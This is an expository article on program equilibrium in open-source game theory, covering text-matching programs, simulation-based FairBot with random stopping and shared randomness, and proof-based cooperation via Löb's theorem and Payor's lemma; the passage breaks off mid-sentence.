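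Two programs can also recognise each other without recognising copies of themselves. Howard calls them P and Q and says that a small change to his algorithm would produce them. One way is to give both programs the same stored data, containing the instructions of P and Q. Each program can then reconstruct the other's full text from this data without storing the data twice.

If Row submits P and Column submits Q, both get 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. In a tournament with five copies of each, every program would get 14 points, 10 from the five copies of the other program and 4 from the other four copies of itself. But the players must agree on both the texts and who submits which, because if both submit P, both defect.

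### Whether two copies are two players

Howard presents MIRROR as a model of an argument for cooperating that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport put forward in 1966. If both players are fully rational, know this about each other and are in the same situation, Row can infer that Column will reach the same decision, just as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. The only possible results are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. Douglas Hofstadter later called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

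Rapoport's argument is controversial, partly because people rarely know how similar their reasoning is. Two programs can establish that they are identical by comparing their texts, and identical programs make the same move if they receive the same input and use no random numbers. However, MIRROR cooperates with its copy because it contains an instruction to do so, not because it applies Rapoport's argument. As Filan points out, such a program does not calculate expected payoffs.

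Howard concludes that two programs that recognise each other are separate individuals, in the same way as human twins. In the version that compares subroutines, the programs could differ in everything except their approach to this one game and still recognise each other. This is his reply to the possible objection that two players with the same program are really a single player, so that no prisoner's dilemma takes place.

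He also distinguishes their cooperation from cooperation between relatives in biology. When two relatives share a gene, the gene benefits from the success of both, so one can represent its benefit by adding their payoffs.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. MIRROR's payoffs remain 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a copy that could defect alone would still gain a point. The programs P and Q also support Howard's reply, since they cooperate with each other without being copies.

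The objection is even weaker in the program game, because the players are the people who submit the programs, and either could have submitted a different one.

### Green beards

Evolutionary biologists have discussed a similar form of recognition, known as the green-beard effect. A single gene would give its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and make them behave altruistically towards anyone with the label. Carriers would then help each other even if they were not close relatives. The arrangement is vulnerable to a mutant that has the beard without the altruism, because it receives help and gives none.

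Howard describes his program as the extreme case where the label is the gene itself. To pass MIRROR's test, an opponent must have MIRROR's entire text, including the instruction to cooperate with MIRROR. An opponent that changes this instruction also changes the label. In 1988, Howard doubted that green beards existed in nature, and he thought it even less likely that organisms recognise each other's genetic code directly.

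Comparing program text protects against defectors only if the program checks the whole text. If a program cooperates whenever the opponent's code contains a certain phrase (a "green beard"), a defector can include the phrase, as one did in a real tournament. A defector can also fool a partial check with a decoy subroutine. Even a full comparison is safe only if the code shown to the opponent is the code that runs.

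### Judging a program by its text or by its behaviour

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, distinguish having the same source code from being the same program. They define a program as a rule that assigns a move to every text it might receive, and many different texts can express one rule. They consider a player who cooperates if the opponent's program behaves the same way as the player's own. Differences in spacing and wording would then not matter, but no program can carry out this test in general.

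No general test can determine whether two programs behave identically, because it would solve the halting problem. For any computation, one can write a program that counts the characters in its opponent's code and runs the computation for that many steps, so the program always halts. It defects if the computation has ended by then and cooperates otherwise. If the computation never ends, the program behaves exactly like the unconditional cooperator, but if it does end, the program defects against every opponent whose code is long enough. Testing whether the program behaves identically to the unconditional cooperator would therefore reveal whether the computation ends, which Turing proved no general test can do.

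Van der Hoek and his co-authors replace the text comparison with conditions on the opponent's move, written in a simple formal language. They look for outcomes in which each player's condition justifies their move, so the wording of the conditions no longer matters. But if each player cooperates on condition that the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify, as they did in the equations for two matchers.

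Even a perfect test of behaviour would not classify all the text-matching programs as equivalent. Let M be the version that cooperates if the texts are equal, and M′ the version that defects if they differ. The table shows each program's moves.

| | Against M | Against M′ | Against any other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | C | D | D |
| **M′** | D | C | D |

M and M′ express the same idea, but the phrase "this program" refers to a different text in each, so they follow different rules and behave differently against M and against M′. Filan raises this difficulty in the interview. He wonders whether one could define a class of impartial programs, then count two programs as alike if they act alike towards its members, but he notes that this definition may be circular unless it starts from some simple program.

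The careless copy of MIRROR compares its opponents' text with the original's, so it makes the same move as MIRROR against every opponent. MIRROR nevertheless cooperates with its exact copy and defects against the careless one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses the term "behaviourist" for programs that avoid this by making the same move against any two opponents whose moves always match.

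A program that only runs its opponent and never reads the opponent's code is not necessarily behaviourist, because its output can still depend on details of that code. Suppose Column submits the matcher, and Row wants to know whether the fifth character of Column's code is an "a".

1. Row's program runs the matcher on the code of a third program, which cooperates if the fifth character of its opponent's code is an "a" and otherwise defects.
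2. To find out what this third program will do, the matcher runs it on the matcher's own code.
3. The third program reads the fifth character and outputs the corresponding move.
4. The matcher copies that move, and Row's program now knows the answer.

Cooper and colleagues define a simulationist program in a way that rules out comparing program text. Such a program may use its opponents only by running them, and only on the programs in the game or on other simulationist programs. The definition is recursive, and its base case is programs that make no use of their opponents, such as the unconditional defector.

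A conditional cooperator only has to determine the move its opponent makes against it, not the opponent's whole behaviour. It can do this by running the opponent if the simulation is certain to end.

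## Simulating the opponent with a random chance of stopping

Two matchers run each other forever because every call starts another. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld fixes this by giving each call a small probability ε (epsilon) of stopping, which the player chooses in advance, for example 0.05. He calls the resulting program ε-grounded FairBot.

```
with probability ε, cooperate
otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's source code
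and output the move that the opponent's program outputs
```

The last two lines are the matcher. Only the first line is new.

### FairBot against its own copy

Suppose Row and Column both submit FairBot with ε = 0.05. Call the copies A and B, and let the computer start with Row's move, A(B).

1. A draws a random number. With a probability of 5 per cent it cooperates at once. Otherwise it runs B on A's source code.
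2. The simulated B makes its own draw. With a probability of 5 per cent it cooperates at once, and otherwise it runs A on B's source code.
3. The calls continue until one of the programs draws the 5 per cent chance and outputs C.
4. The program one level up copies this C, the program above that copies it again, and so on until A outputs C.

Every run has the same chance of being the last, so the chain takes 1/ε runs on average, which is 20 here. No fixed number of runs is certain to be enough, but the chance that the chain is still going after 100 runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This chance shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Column's move requires a separate chain, which also ends in C.

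Chance affects how long the programs run but not what they output. The equations for two matchers, a = b and b = a, had both CC and DD as solutions. If a and b are instead the probabilities that Row and Column cooperate, two FairBots give a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = ε + (1 − ε)a, and the only solution is a = b = 1. If the first line of both programs made them defect instead of cooperate, the only solution would be a = b = 0. The move in the first line therefore determines whether the two programs reach CC or DD.

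The random stop also gives a solution when a matcher meets an opposer, a pairing that had none without it. If Row's matcher becomes a FairBot, Column's opposer cooperates with probability b = 1 − a, where a is Row's probability of cooperating, so a = 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.05, Row cooperates about 51 per cent of the time.

Only one of the two programs needs the random stop. The result for two such programs in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) allows one player's ε to be zero, which makes that player's program a plain matcher. The players can also choose different values of ε. Differences in spacing and wording don't matter, because neither program compares texts. FairBot also cooperates with programs that search for proofs about their opponents, but it cannot cooperate reliably with a text-matching program, which defects against every text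 except its own.

### When cooperating is the best reply

FairBot can be exploited, because its first line sometimes makes it cooperate with a defector. Whether two copies of FairBot form an equilibrium therefore depends on ε.

Suppose that the opponent's program cooperates with FairBot with probability p. FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated opponent, so it cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 if the other cooperates and gives up 1 by cooperating. Starting from the 1 that each gets for mutual defection, the opponent earns 1 + 2q − p on average. Substituting for q gives

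1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff increases with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. A copy of FairBot also earns 2, so two copies form a program equilibrium. If ε is above 1/2, the opponent does better by defecting, because FairBot cooperates too often regardless of what the opponent does.

An unconditional defector has p = 0 and earns 1 + 2ε, which is 2ε more than it would get from mutual defection. FairBot gets 1 − ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the programs run longer.

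| ε | Average runs against a copy | Defector's payoff | FairBot's payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 1.80 | 0.60 |

The limit of 1/2 depends on the payoffs. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, the limit is 1 − c/b. Oesterheld uses the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, so b is 3, c is 1 and the limit is 2/3.

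The calculation assumes that the opponent's program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. It receives the same input, FairBot's source code, in both cases. If it could also read a clock or check how many programs were waiting for its answer, it might cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, earning 3.

### The link to repeated games

Read from the bottom up, the chain of calls resembles the rounds of a repeated game. The last program in the chain cooperates without having observed anything, as tit-for-tat does in the first round. Each program above it copies the move of the program below it.

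The payoffs also match the average payoffs per round in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ends with probability ε after each round. An unconditional defector gets 3 against tit-for-tat in the first round and 1 in every later round. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the two extra points add 2ε per round, which equals the defector's gain against FairBot.

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes tit-for-tat as only very slightly exploitable and says that a program built from a repeated-game strategy is as exploitable as the strategy itself. He measures exploitability by how far an opponent can get ahead. A defector gets ahead of FairBot by 3ε, or 0.15 points when ε is 0.05. A selfish opponent has no reason to defect, since it would earn 1.10 points instead of 2. FairBot therefore loses points this way mainly against opponents that would defect anyway.

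Oesterheld generalises the construction to other two-player games as ε-grounded πBot. The programmer supplies an opening move, which the program plays with probability ε, and a policy π, which gives a response to each move the simulated opponent might make. The policy can depend only on the opponent's latest move, so the program cannot follow a grim trigger strategy, which defects forever after a single defection, or a strategy that also depends on the program's own previous move.

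A single simulation also limits which outcomes the program can support. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a trust game in which a sender can keep 3 dollars or send them to a receiver. The money doubles if sent, and the receiver either keeps all 6 dollars or returns 4. Suppose the sender's program simulates the receiver's program once and sends the money if the simulated receiver returns 4.

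A receiver who always returns 4 dollars earns 2. If the receiver instead keeps everything a quarter of the time, the simulated receiver still returns 4 dollars three quarters of the time, so the sender sends the money that often. The receiver then averages 3 dollars each time the money arrives, or 2.25 overall. The receiver earns more because the simulation and the real game use separate random draws, so it sometimes returns 4 dollars in the simulation but keeps everything in the real game.

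A player benefits from deviating occasionally if the gain is greater than the loss from the other player's response. The greedy receiver gains 4 dollars but loses only 2 when the sender keeps the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 but loses 2 when FairBot responds, so mutual cooperation continues if FairBot responds often enough.

The sender can solve the problem by simulating the receiver twice and sending the money only if both simulations are fair. A receiver who is greedy a quarter of the time then gets the money only 9/16 of the time and earns about 1.69 on average. These simulations end because the receiver's program can output "return 4" without running anything. If both programs simulate, running the other one twice can make the computation endless again.

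### Why three players break the method

With three players, the obvious extension of FairBot is to cooperate with probability ε and otherwise simulate both opponents. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the average for n opponents as n(1 − ε). The runs form a branching process, so if this average exceeds 1, they tend to multiply instead of dying out.

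Cooper and colleagues work out how likely such a computation is to end. Let h be the probability that it does. The program stops at once with probability ε, and otherwise both of its simulations have to end, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

This equation has the solutions h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). For ε below 1/2, the smaller solution is correct. When ε is 0.05, the computation has about a 5.3 per cent chance of ending. An ε above 1/2 would ensure that it ends, but each program would then ignore its opponents more than half the time.

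The program can avoid this by picking one opponent at random and simulating only that one. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player dilemma where each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2. If every program copies the player it simulates, full cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The other programs don't need to identify the first defector, because they can punish it by defecting themselves.

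In other games, the punishment has to target a particular player. Cooper and colleagues describe a game where players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 points to everyone or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing, move 3 points from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 points from player 3 to player 2. Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting. Player 3 can retaliate by defecting too, but player 2 loses only 3 points from that, so player 1 must also move 3 points from player 2 to player 3 to make defection unprofitable.

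If player 1's program simulates only player 2's program and finds a defection, it cannot determine whether player 2 defected first or was retaliating against player 3. If it attributes the first defection to the wrong player, it gives 3 points to the one who defected first. Player 1's program needs to reconstruct what players 2 and 3 did and in what order.

### Stopping together with shared random numbers

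Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by making the simulations stop together. Each program's input includes an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and when the program simulates other programs, it sets which list they receive.

Suppose first that the players share one list. It begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.87, 0.02, and ε is 0.05.

1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. The count is three, so it reconstructs three earlier rounds.
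2. For the first round, it runs every player's program, including its own, on the part of the list that starts at 0.02. This number is below ε, so each program plays its opening move.
3. For the second round, it runs them all on the part that starts at 0.87. Each of them counts one earlier round, reconstructs it and responds.
4. For the third round, it runs them all on the part that starts at 0.31. Each of them now responds to two earlier rounds.
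5. The program responds to all three rounds according to its policy, and this response is its actual move.

Each simulation has fewer rounds to reconstruct than the program that started it, so the process must end. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds will follow, so it cannot detect that it is in a simulation. The policy can now use the whole history, for example to follow a grim trigger strategy or identify the first player to defect.

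The programs still repeat much of their work. With three players and three earlier rounds, working out one move takes 64 program runs. When ε is 0.05, the average number of earlier rounds is 19, and that many rounds would take about 275 billion runs, most of them duplicates. If the computer stores and reuses each result, 19 rounds require only 57 simulations, three for each round. Cooper and colleagues prove that for small ε the expected running time is infinite without such storage. With it, the expected time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided that the policies are quick to compute.

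With shared randomness, the programs can support any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, provided that each player gets more than their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can secure when all the others try to hold their payoff down, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. The theorem covers nearly all the payoffs that text matching can support.

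A player could try to escape detection by using private random numbers that the others cannot reproduce. The programs therefore replace a simulated move with a marker whenever the simulated program reads its private numbers, and the policies can punish that use. Filan thought players would find it hard to agree on this rule, because whether a player uses private randomness seems like their own business. Oesterheld accepted that the rule may be unnecessary in some games. But if a thief chooses at random which of 20 resources to steal, the others may have to treat any private randomness as suspicious.

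Filan also objected that the players would have to agree on which of the world's many public sources of random numbers to use and how to turn it into a signal to stop. Oesterheld described this as a drawback that the original FairBot does not have. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still halt, but they no longer correspond exactly to a repeated game. If they use different random sources, they lose the benefits of shared randomness.

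The players might also create a shared list themselves. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a random seed in their program. The programs combine the seeds and use the result to generate the list. No player can bias the list as long as another chooses their seed at random. But a finite seed allows only a finite number of possible rounds. A program that could detect that it was in the last round could defect safely, because no other program would be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that detecting this would take too much computation if the seeds were long, but they leave the question open.

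Two earlier proposals coordinate the simulations from outside the programs. Cooper and colleagues report that DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) used a device that makes all the programs stop at the same depth. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs must also disclose the exact probabilities with which they choose their moves, whereas Cooper and colleagues' programs only need to sample individual moves.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the players a device that simulates the whole interaction. Before choosing their moves, the players watch a simulated version of themselves play the game. With probability 1 − ε, the simulated players have also watched a simulation, and so on. The players all see the same history, so they can respond to it together. They also cannot tell whether they are in the real game or in a simulation, a condition known as self-locating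 doubt. A player tempted to defect has to consider that it may be in a simulation watched by players who have yet to move. The setup also yields a folk theorem.

### What simulation cannot do without shared randomness

If the players have no shared list, each program can give its own private list to every program it simulates. The computation still ends, but each program reconstructs a different history. In the interview, Oesterheld calls this history "complete fiction". A player may have defected in one program's history, so that program punishes the player, while in another program's history everybody cooperated.

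Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
- A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If only one does so and the other two cooperate, the lawyer's client gets 9 and the others get 10. A single lawyer has no effect on defectors.
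- If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.

If pirate 1 defects, the other two can keep it from getting 14 pieces only by both hiring lawyers. With shared randomness, they detect the defection together and both hire lawyers. Now suppose they have no shared randomness and pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. Each of the others detects this at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both hire one only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75 pieces. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Either way, pirate 1 gets more than the 10 pieces it would get by cooperating.

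This example leads to a general test. Suppose that a player deviates with some probability and each of the others independently responds with the same probability. The programs cannot support the outcome if the player can gain from this whatever responses the others choose. They can support it if every possible deviation brings a definite loss. The test leaves only borderline cases undecided.

The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because its payoffs are a sum of separate effects, one for each player's move, so it doesn't matter whether the other players' responses coincide. For games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem even without shared randomness. The game in which player 1 moves points between players 2 and 3 is also of this kind, and full cooperation is an equilibrium in that game if ε is below 1/6.

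More elaborate simulations can support some additional outcomes, as the sender's double simulation does in the trust game. But Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no program that relies only on simulation can make full cooperation an equilibrium for the pirates. Their proof does not cover programs that punish others by refusing to halt.

In the proof, the depth of a program's run is the number of levels of simulation below it. A program can observe what the others do only at depths smaller than its own. If a program defects only at depth t or more, the others can detect this only at depth t + 1 or more.

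1. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least 3/4 of the time. Suppose that pirate 1 defects at depth t and beyond.
2. To deter this with lawyers, pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time.
3. Pirate 2 could then defect at depth t + 1 and beyond. To deter that, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time.
4. This contradicts the choice of t as the greatest such depth.

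Text matching does not have this problem, because if pirate 1 submits a different program, the other two programs both find the difference with certainty and hire a lawyer. Simulation tolerates harmless differences in the text, but without shared randomness it supports fewer outcomes than text matching. Exactly which outcomes simulation can support is an open question, even for two players.

### Avoiding the long chain of calls

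Filan objects that FairBot is wasteful because two copies with a small ε call each other many times before returning C, which was certain from the start. Searching for a proof that the opponent cooperates would take the same time for any ε.

Oesterheld agreed that this was basically right but replied that the computer does not have to carry out every call. A clever compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) could detect that the two programs will only call each other until one stops. It could then draw the length of the chain at random and apply the programs' responses directly. Two FairBots only copy C at every level, so the compiler could output C at once.

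This reply works for opponents that the compiler can analyse. But simulation also works on programs that are hard to analyse, such as large neural networks, and the calls may still be necessary against those.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* explores a way to avoid nested simulation altogether. It calls a program "nice" if the program cooperates with any opponent it predicts will cooperate in return. The aim is to cooperate with nice programs and defect against the rest, and the difficulty is recognising which programs are nice.

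The post's first idea is to run the opponent against an unconditional cooperator. This test fails because the opponent can detect which program it is facing and behave differently in the real game. The second idea is an inspector that edits the opponent's code, replacing any simulation of the inspector with the answer C, and then checks whether the edited program could still defect. FairBot passes this test because both of its branches now output C.

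When the inspector plays against its own copy, both defect. The copy analyses its opponent without running it, so it contains no simulation for the edit to replace, and the inspector cannot determine what the copy will do.

One nice program in the post is a limited matcher that defects if it has no answer after one second. The inspector would cooperate with the matcher but might take too long to simulate, in which case the matcher would defect and the inspector would get 0. The matcher is unlikely to time out against FairBot for ordinary values of ε, although the post says it would do so just as readily. When ε is 0.05, the matcher and FairBot make about 40 calls on average, which normally takes far less than a second. The inspector's analysis could take much longer.

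## Proving that the opponent will cooperate

A program can also work out what its opponent will do by proving it from the opponent's code, without running that code. The proof-based FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it.

```
search for a proof of at most k characters
    that the opponent's program cooperates with this program
if there is one, cooperate
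otherwise, defect
```

The number k is the proof budget. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and other authors call it DupocBot. Barasz and colleagues study a version with no limit on the search, which cooperates if a proof of any length exists. No real program could finish an unlimited search that finds nothing, but removing the limit simplifies the logic because there is no need to track proof lengths. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first demonstration that two such programs cooperate.

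### Formal proofs

A formal system consists of a set of symbols, some starting assumptions called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from earlier ones. A formal proof is a finite list of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The last line is the statement proved. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a program can search for a proof by checking every text of up to k characters in alphabetical order.

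The usual system is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition and multiplication. One can encode a program's text as a number and its run as a calculation, so the system can also express claims about programs, such as "B cooperates with A", as statements about numbers.

Some of these statements are easy to prove. The unconditional cooperator's only instruction is to output C, so a short proof shows that it cooperates with DupocBot, and DupocBot cooperates in return. But the proof has to fit within the budget. Critch and colleagues point out that 10 characters are too few to prove even that the unconditional defector defects. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be plenty in any reasonable system.

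### Why two copies seem bound to defect

Suppose Row and Column both submit DupocBot with the same very large budget. Row's copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that Column's copy cooperates. Such a proof would apparently have to show that Column's copy finds a proof that Row's copy cooperates. That proof would in turn have to show that Row's copy finds a proof about Column's copy, and so on. The full proof would be infinitely long, so it would not fit into any budget. Neither program has an instruction to go first, so both searches should fail and both programs should defect.

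Nearly everyone finds this argument convincing. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists considered the question without hints, and all of them, including Critch, got it wrong at first. Critch and colleagues later put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95 per cent predicted defection after some five minutes of small-group discussion.

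Another argument also wrongly predicts defection, because both results look consistent, as they did for two matchers. If the programs cooperate, there may be a proof that they do, which would explain why they cooperate. If they defect, there is no such proof, which would explain why they defect. The mistake is to conclude from this that no short proof can settle the matter, so both searches fail and the programs defect.

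Nested simulation has to run the opponent, the opponent's simulation of the first program, and so on, but a proof about a program does not have to retrace the program's run. A proof that Column's copy cooperates only has to show that a suitable proof exists for Column's copy to find. It can do this without containing that other proof, just as one can prove that a number has a prime factor without finding the factor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 removes the remaining circularity.

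### Löb's theorem

Formal proofs are texts, so one can encode them as numbers too. Peano Arithmetic can therefore express the statement "p has a proof in Peano Arithmetic", which logicians write as □p. They write "if p is provable, then p" as □p → p, with an arrow for "if … then".

A system is sound if everything it proves is true. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, □p → p is true for every statement p, and one might expect the system to be able to prove it. Löb's theorem is that it can do so only when it can prove p itself:

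If the system proves □p → p, then it proves p.

For example, let p be the false statement 0 = 1. If the system proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof. In other words, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's theorem helps conditional cooperators because it guarantees that they will cooperate if a proof of their cooperation would provably lead them to cooperate. Critch and colleagues retell a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan argues that, by Löb's theorem, the cure is bound to work.

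The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If the system proves a statement a, it also proves □a.
- The system proves that if a → b and a are both provable, then b is provable.
- The system proves □a → □□a, which means that if a is provable, then it is provable that a is provable.

It also uses a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then p". Arithmetic has no word for "this sentence", so logicians build Ψ with the same trick that lets a program contain its own text without endless quotation. The system proves that Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → p. The proof goes as follows.

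1. If Ψ is provable, then □Ψ → p is provable, because the two are equivalent.
2. If Ψ is provable, then □Ψ is provable, by the third fact.
3. So if Ψ is provable, p is provable too, by the second fact. The system can carry out these three steps itself, so it proves □Ψ → □p.
4. By assumption, the system proves □p → p. Together with step 3, this gives □Ψ → p.
5. The statement □Ψ → p is equivalent to Ψ, so the system proves Ψ.
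6. By the first fact, the system also proves □Ψ.
7. From steps 4 and 6, the system proves p.

Ψ is hard to connect with anything the two programs do, which Critch and colleagues consider a weakness of the explanation. They conjecture that there is a more natural proof that refers to itself as a whole. It would begin with "This proof is a proof of p". It would follow that p is provable, and then p would follow from the assumption. Whether anyone can make this precise is the first of ten open problems in their paper.

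### Applying the theorem to two programs

Two identical proof-based FairBots with no limit on their proof search will cooperate with each other. Let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □p mean that p is provable in Peano Arithmetic. FairBot's code makes it cooperate with its copy if p has a proof. This can be proved in Peano Arithmetic from the code, so Peano Arithmetic proves □p → p. By Löb's theorem, it also proves p. Both programs therefore find a proof of p and cooperate.

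The two programs do not have to be identical. Suppose Row and Column wrote their programs separately. Let a be the statement "Row's program cooperates with Column's" and let b be "Column's program cooperates with Row's".

1. □b → a, because Row's program cooperates if it finds a proof of b.
2. □a → b, because Column's program cooperates if it finds a proof of a.
3. So if a and b are both provable, then a and b are both true.
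4. If "a and b" is provable, then a and b are each provable.
5. So □(a and b) → (a and b).
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "a and b".

Only the first two lines depend on the programs' code, and they require only that each program cooperates once it has a proof that the other will cooperate. The programs can therefore differ in spacing, wording and even programming language. The two differently worded programs that defected against each other when they compared texts would cooperate if they searched for proofs instead.

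The two players can use different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues require only a shared core, a system in which Löb's theorem holds and whose theorems both players' systems can prove. The core must also be able to prove that both systems can prove its theorems. One player's system could include the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other's could include the axiom that it is inconsistent, and their programs would still cooperate.

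For two matchers, the equations a = b and b = a have both CC and DD as solutions. For two programs that look for proofs, the equations become "a is true exactly if b is provable" and "b is true exactly if a is provable", and only CC satisfies them. Barasz and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the program needs positive evidence to cooperate but not to defect.

### Why no opponent can exploit the program

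The proof-based FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If the formal system is sound, the opponent then does cooperate, so FairBot never gets 0, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Since FairBot is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy, two copies form a program equilibrium.

In the program game, where every program halts, the proof system only has to be consistent for its proofs of cooperation to be correct. If an opponent defects, writing out its run line by line gives a formal proof that it defects. A system that also proved that the opponent cooperates would contradict itself.

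A program that does the opposite of what DupocBot does cannot trick it into cooperating with a defector either. Such an opposer can be written because DupocBot always halts and the opposer has time to run it to the end. If DupocBot cooperated, it would have a proof that the opposer cooperates, yet the opposer would defect. Soundness rules this out, so DupocBot defects and the opposer cooperates. DupocBot and an opposer therefore have a consistent pair of moves, unlike a matcher and an opposer. Although the opposer does cooperate, DupocBot cannot find a proof of this within its budget, because finding one would make DupocBot cooperate and the opposer defect.

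The program also cooperates with the unconditional cooperator, and gets 2 when it could safely have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and designed another program, PrudentBot, to correct it.

### A shorter route through Payor's lemma

James Payor found a lemma that leads to cooperation without Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that if there is a proof that the group will cooperate, then it does cooperate. The lemma requires the group to cooperate if its trustworthiness is provable:

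If the system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If x is true, then it is true whether or not it is provable |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If x is provable, so is anything that follows from it |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | The system has just proved step 4 |
| 6 | x | Steps 3 and 5 |

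The proof needs no sentence Ψ and uses only the first two facts about provability. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, it therefore works in every normal modal logic, a large family of logics in which those two facts hold. Löb's theorem fails in some theories that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The forum entry *Payor's Lemma* mentions the hope that Payor's lemma can replace Löb's theorem in those theories, so that programs could cooperate while uncertain about each other.

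Critch applied the lemma to groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Suppose three programs each use their own proof system, and let □x now mean that all three systems prove x. Each program cooperates if its system proves that the group is trustworthy. Together, these rules satisfy the lemma's assumption, so all three cooperate. The argument takes about six lines, compared with about 18 if one first proves Löb's theorem. Adding a third program doesn't lead to more and more runs, as it did when each program simulated both of its opponents.

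For two programs, the new rule makes A cooperate if it is provable that B would cooperate whenever A's cooperation is provable. Readers of the post worked out that this is equivalent to the proof-based FairBot's rule. If B's cooperation is provable, A's condition is also provable, so A cooperates. Conversely, suppose A cooperates. A's successful proof search can be checked, so A's cooperation is provable, and the system can prove that it is provable. Combined with A's condition, this makes B's cooperation provable.

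Many definitions turn out to be equivalent in this way, so the post *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether any non-equivalent ones are possible. A commenter supplied one, a program that cooperates if the system can prove that the opponent's cooperation is provable. This program is also unexploitable and cooperates with a copy of itself, but the system cannot prove that the program's condition is equivalent to FairBot's.

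One reader of Critch's post objected that the programs would also cooperate if they could prove that no argument for cooperation exists. In logic, "if x is provable, then x" counts as true when x is not provable, so a proof that x has no proof would satisfy the condition. The reader saw no reason for anyone to adopt such a selfless rule. The reply was that, by Löb's theorem, a consistent system can never prove that a statement has no proof at all, only that it has no proof up to some given size.

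Another commenter disliked Löb's theorem as a model of cooperation for a different reason. They wanted agents to cooperate because they see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it, and a self-fulfilling proof does not represent such a choice.

### What changes when the search is finite

DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof within its budget, so it is not enough for a proof of some length to exist. Its code guarantees only that if p has a proof of at most k characters, then p. Löb's theorem does not apply to this weaker statement. The proof of the theorem also moves from "a is provable" to "it is provable that a is provable", and a proof that another proof is valid may be longer than the original, so an argument for a finite budget has to track proof lengths.

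Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem, first posted in 2016 and published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Let p(k) be a statement that depends on a number k. Suppose the system proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. If p(k) is "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy", the assumption follows from the code, so two copies cooperate once k is above the threshold.

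The theorem depends on how efficiently the system handles proofs. Critch and colleagues list four assumptions:

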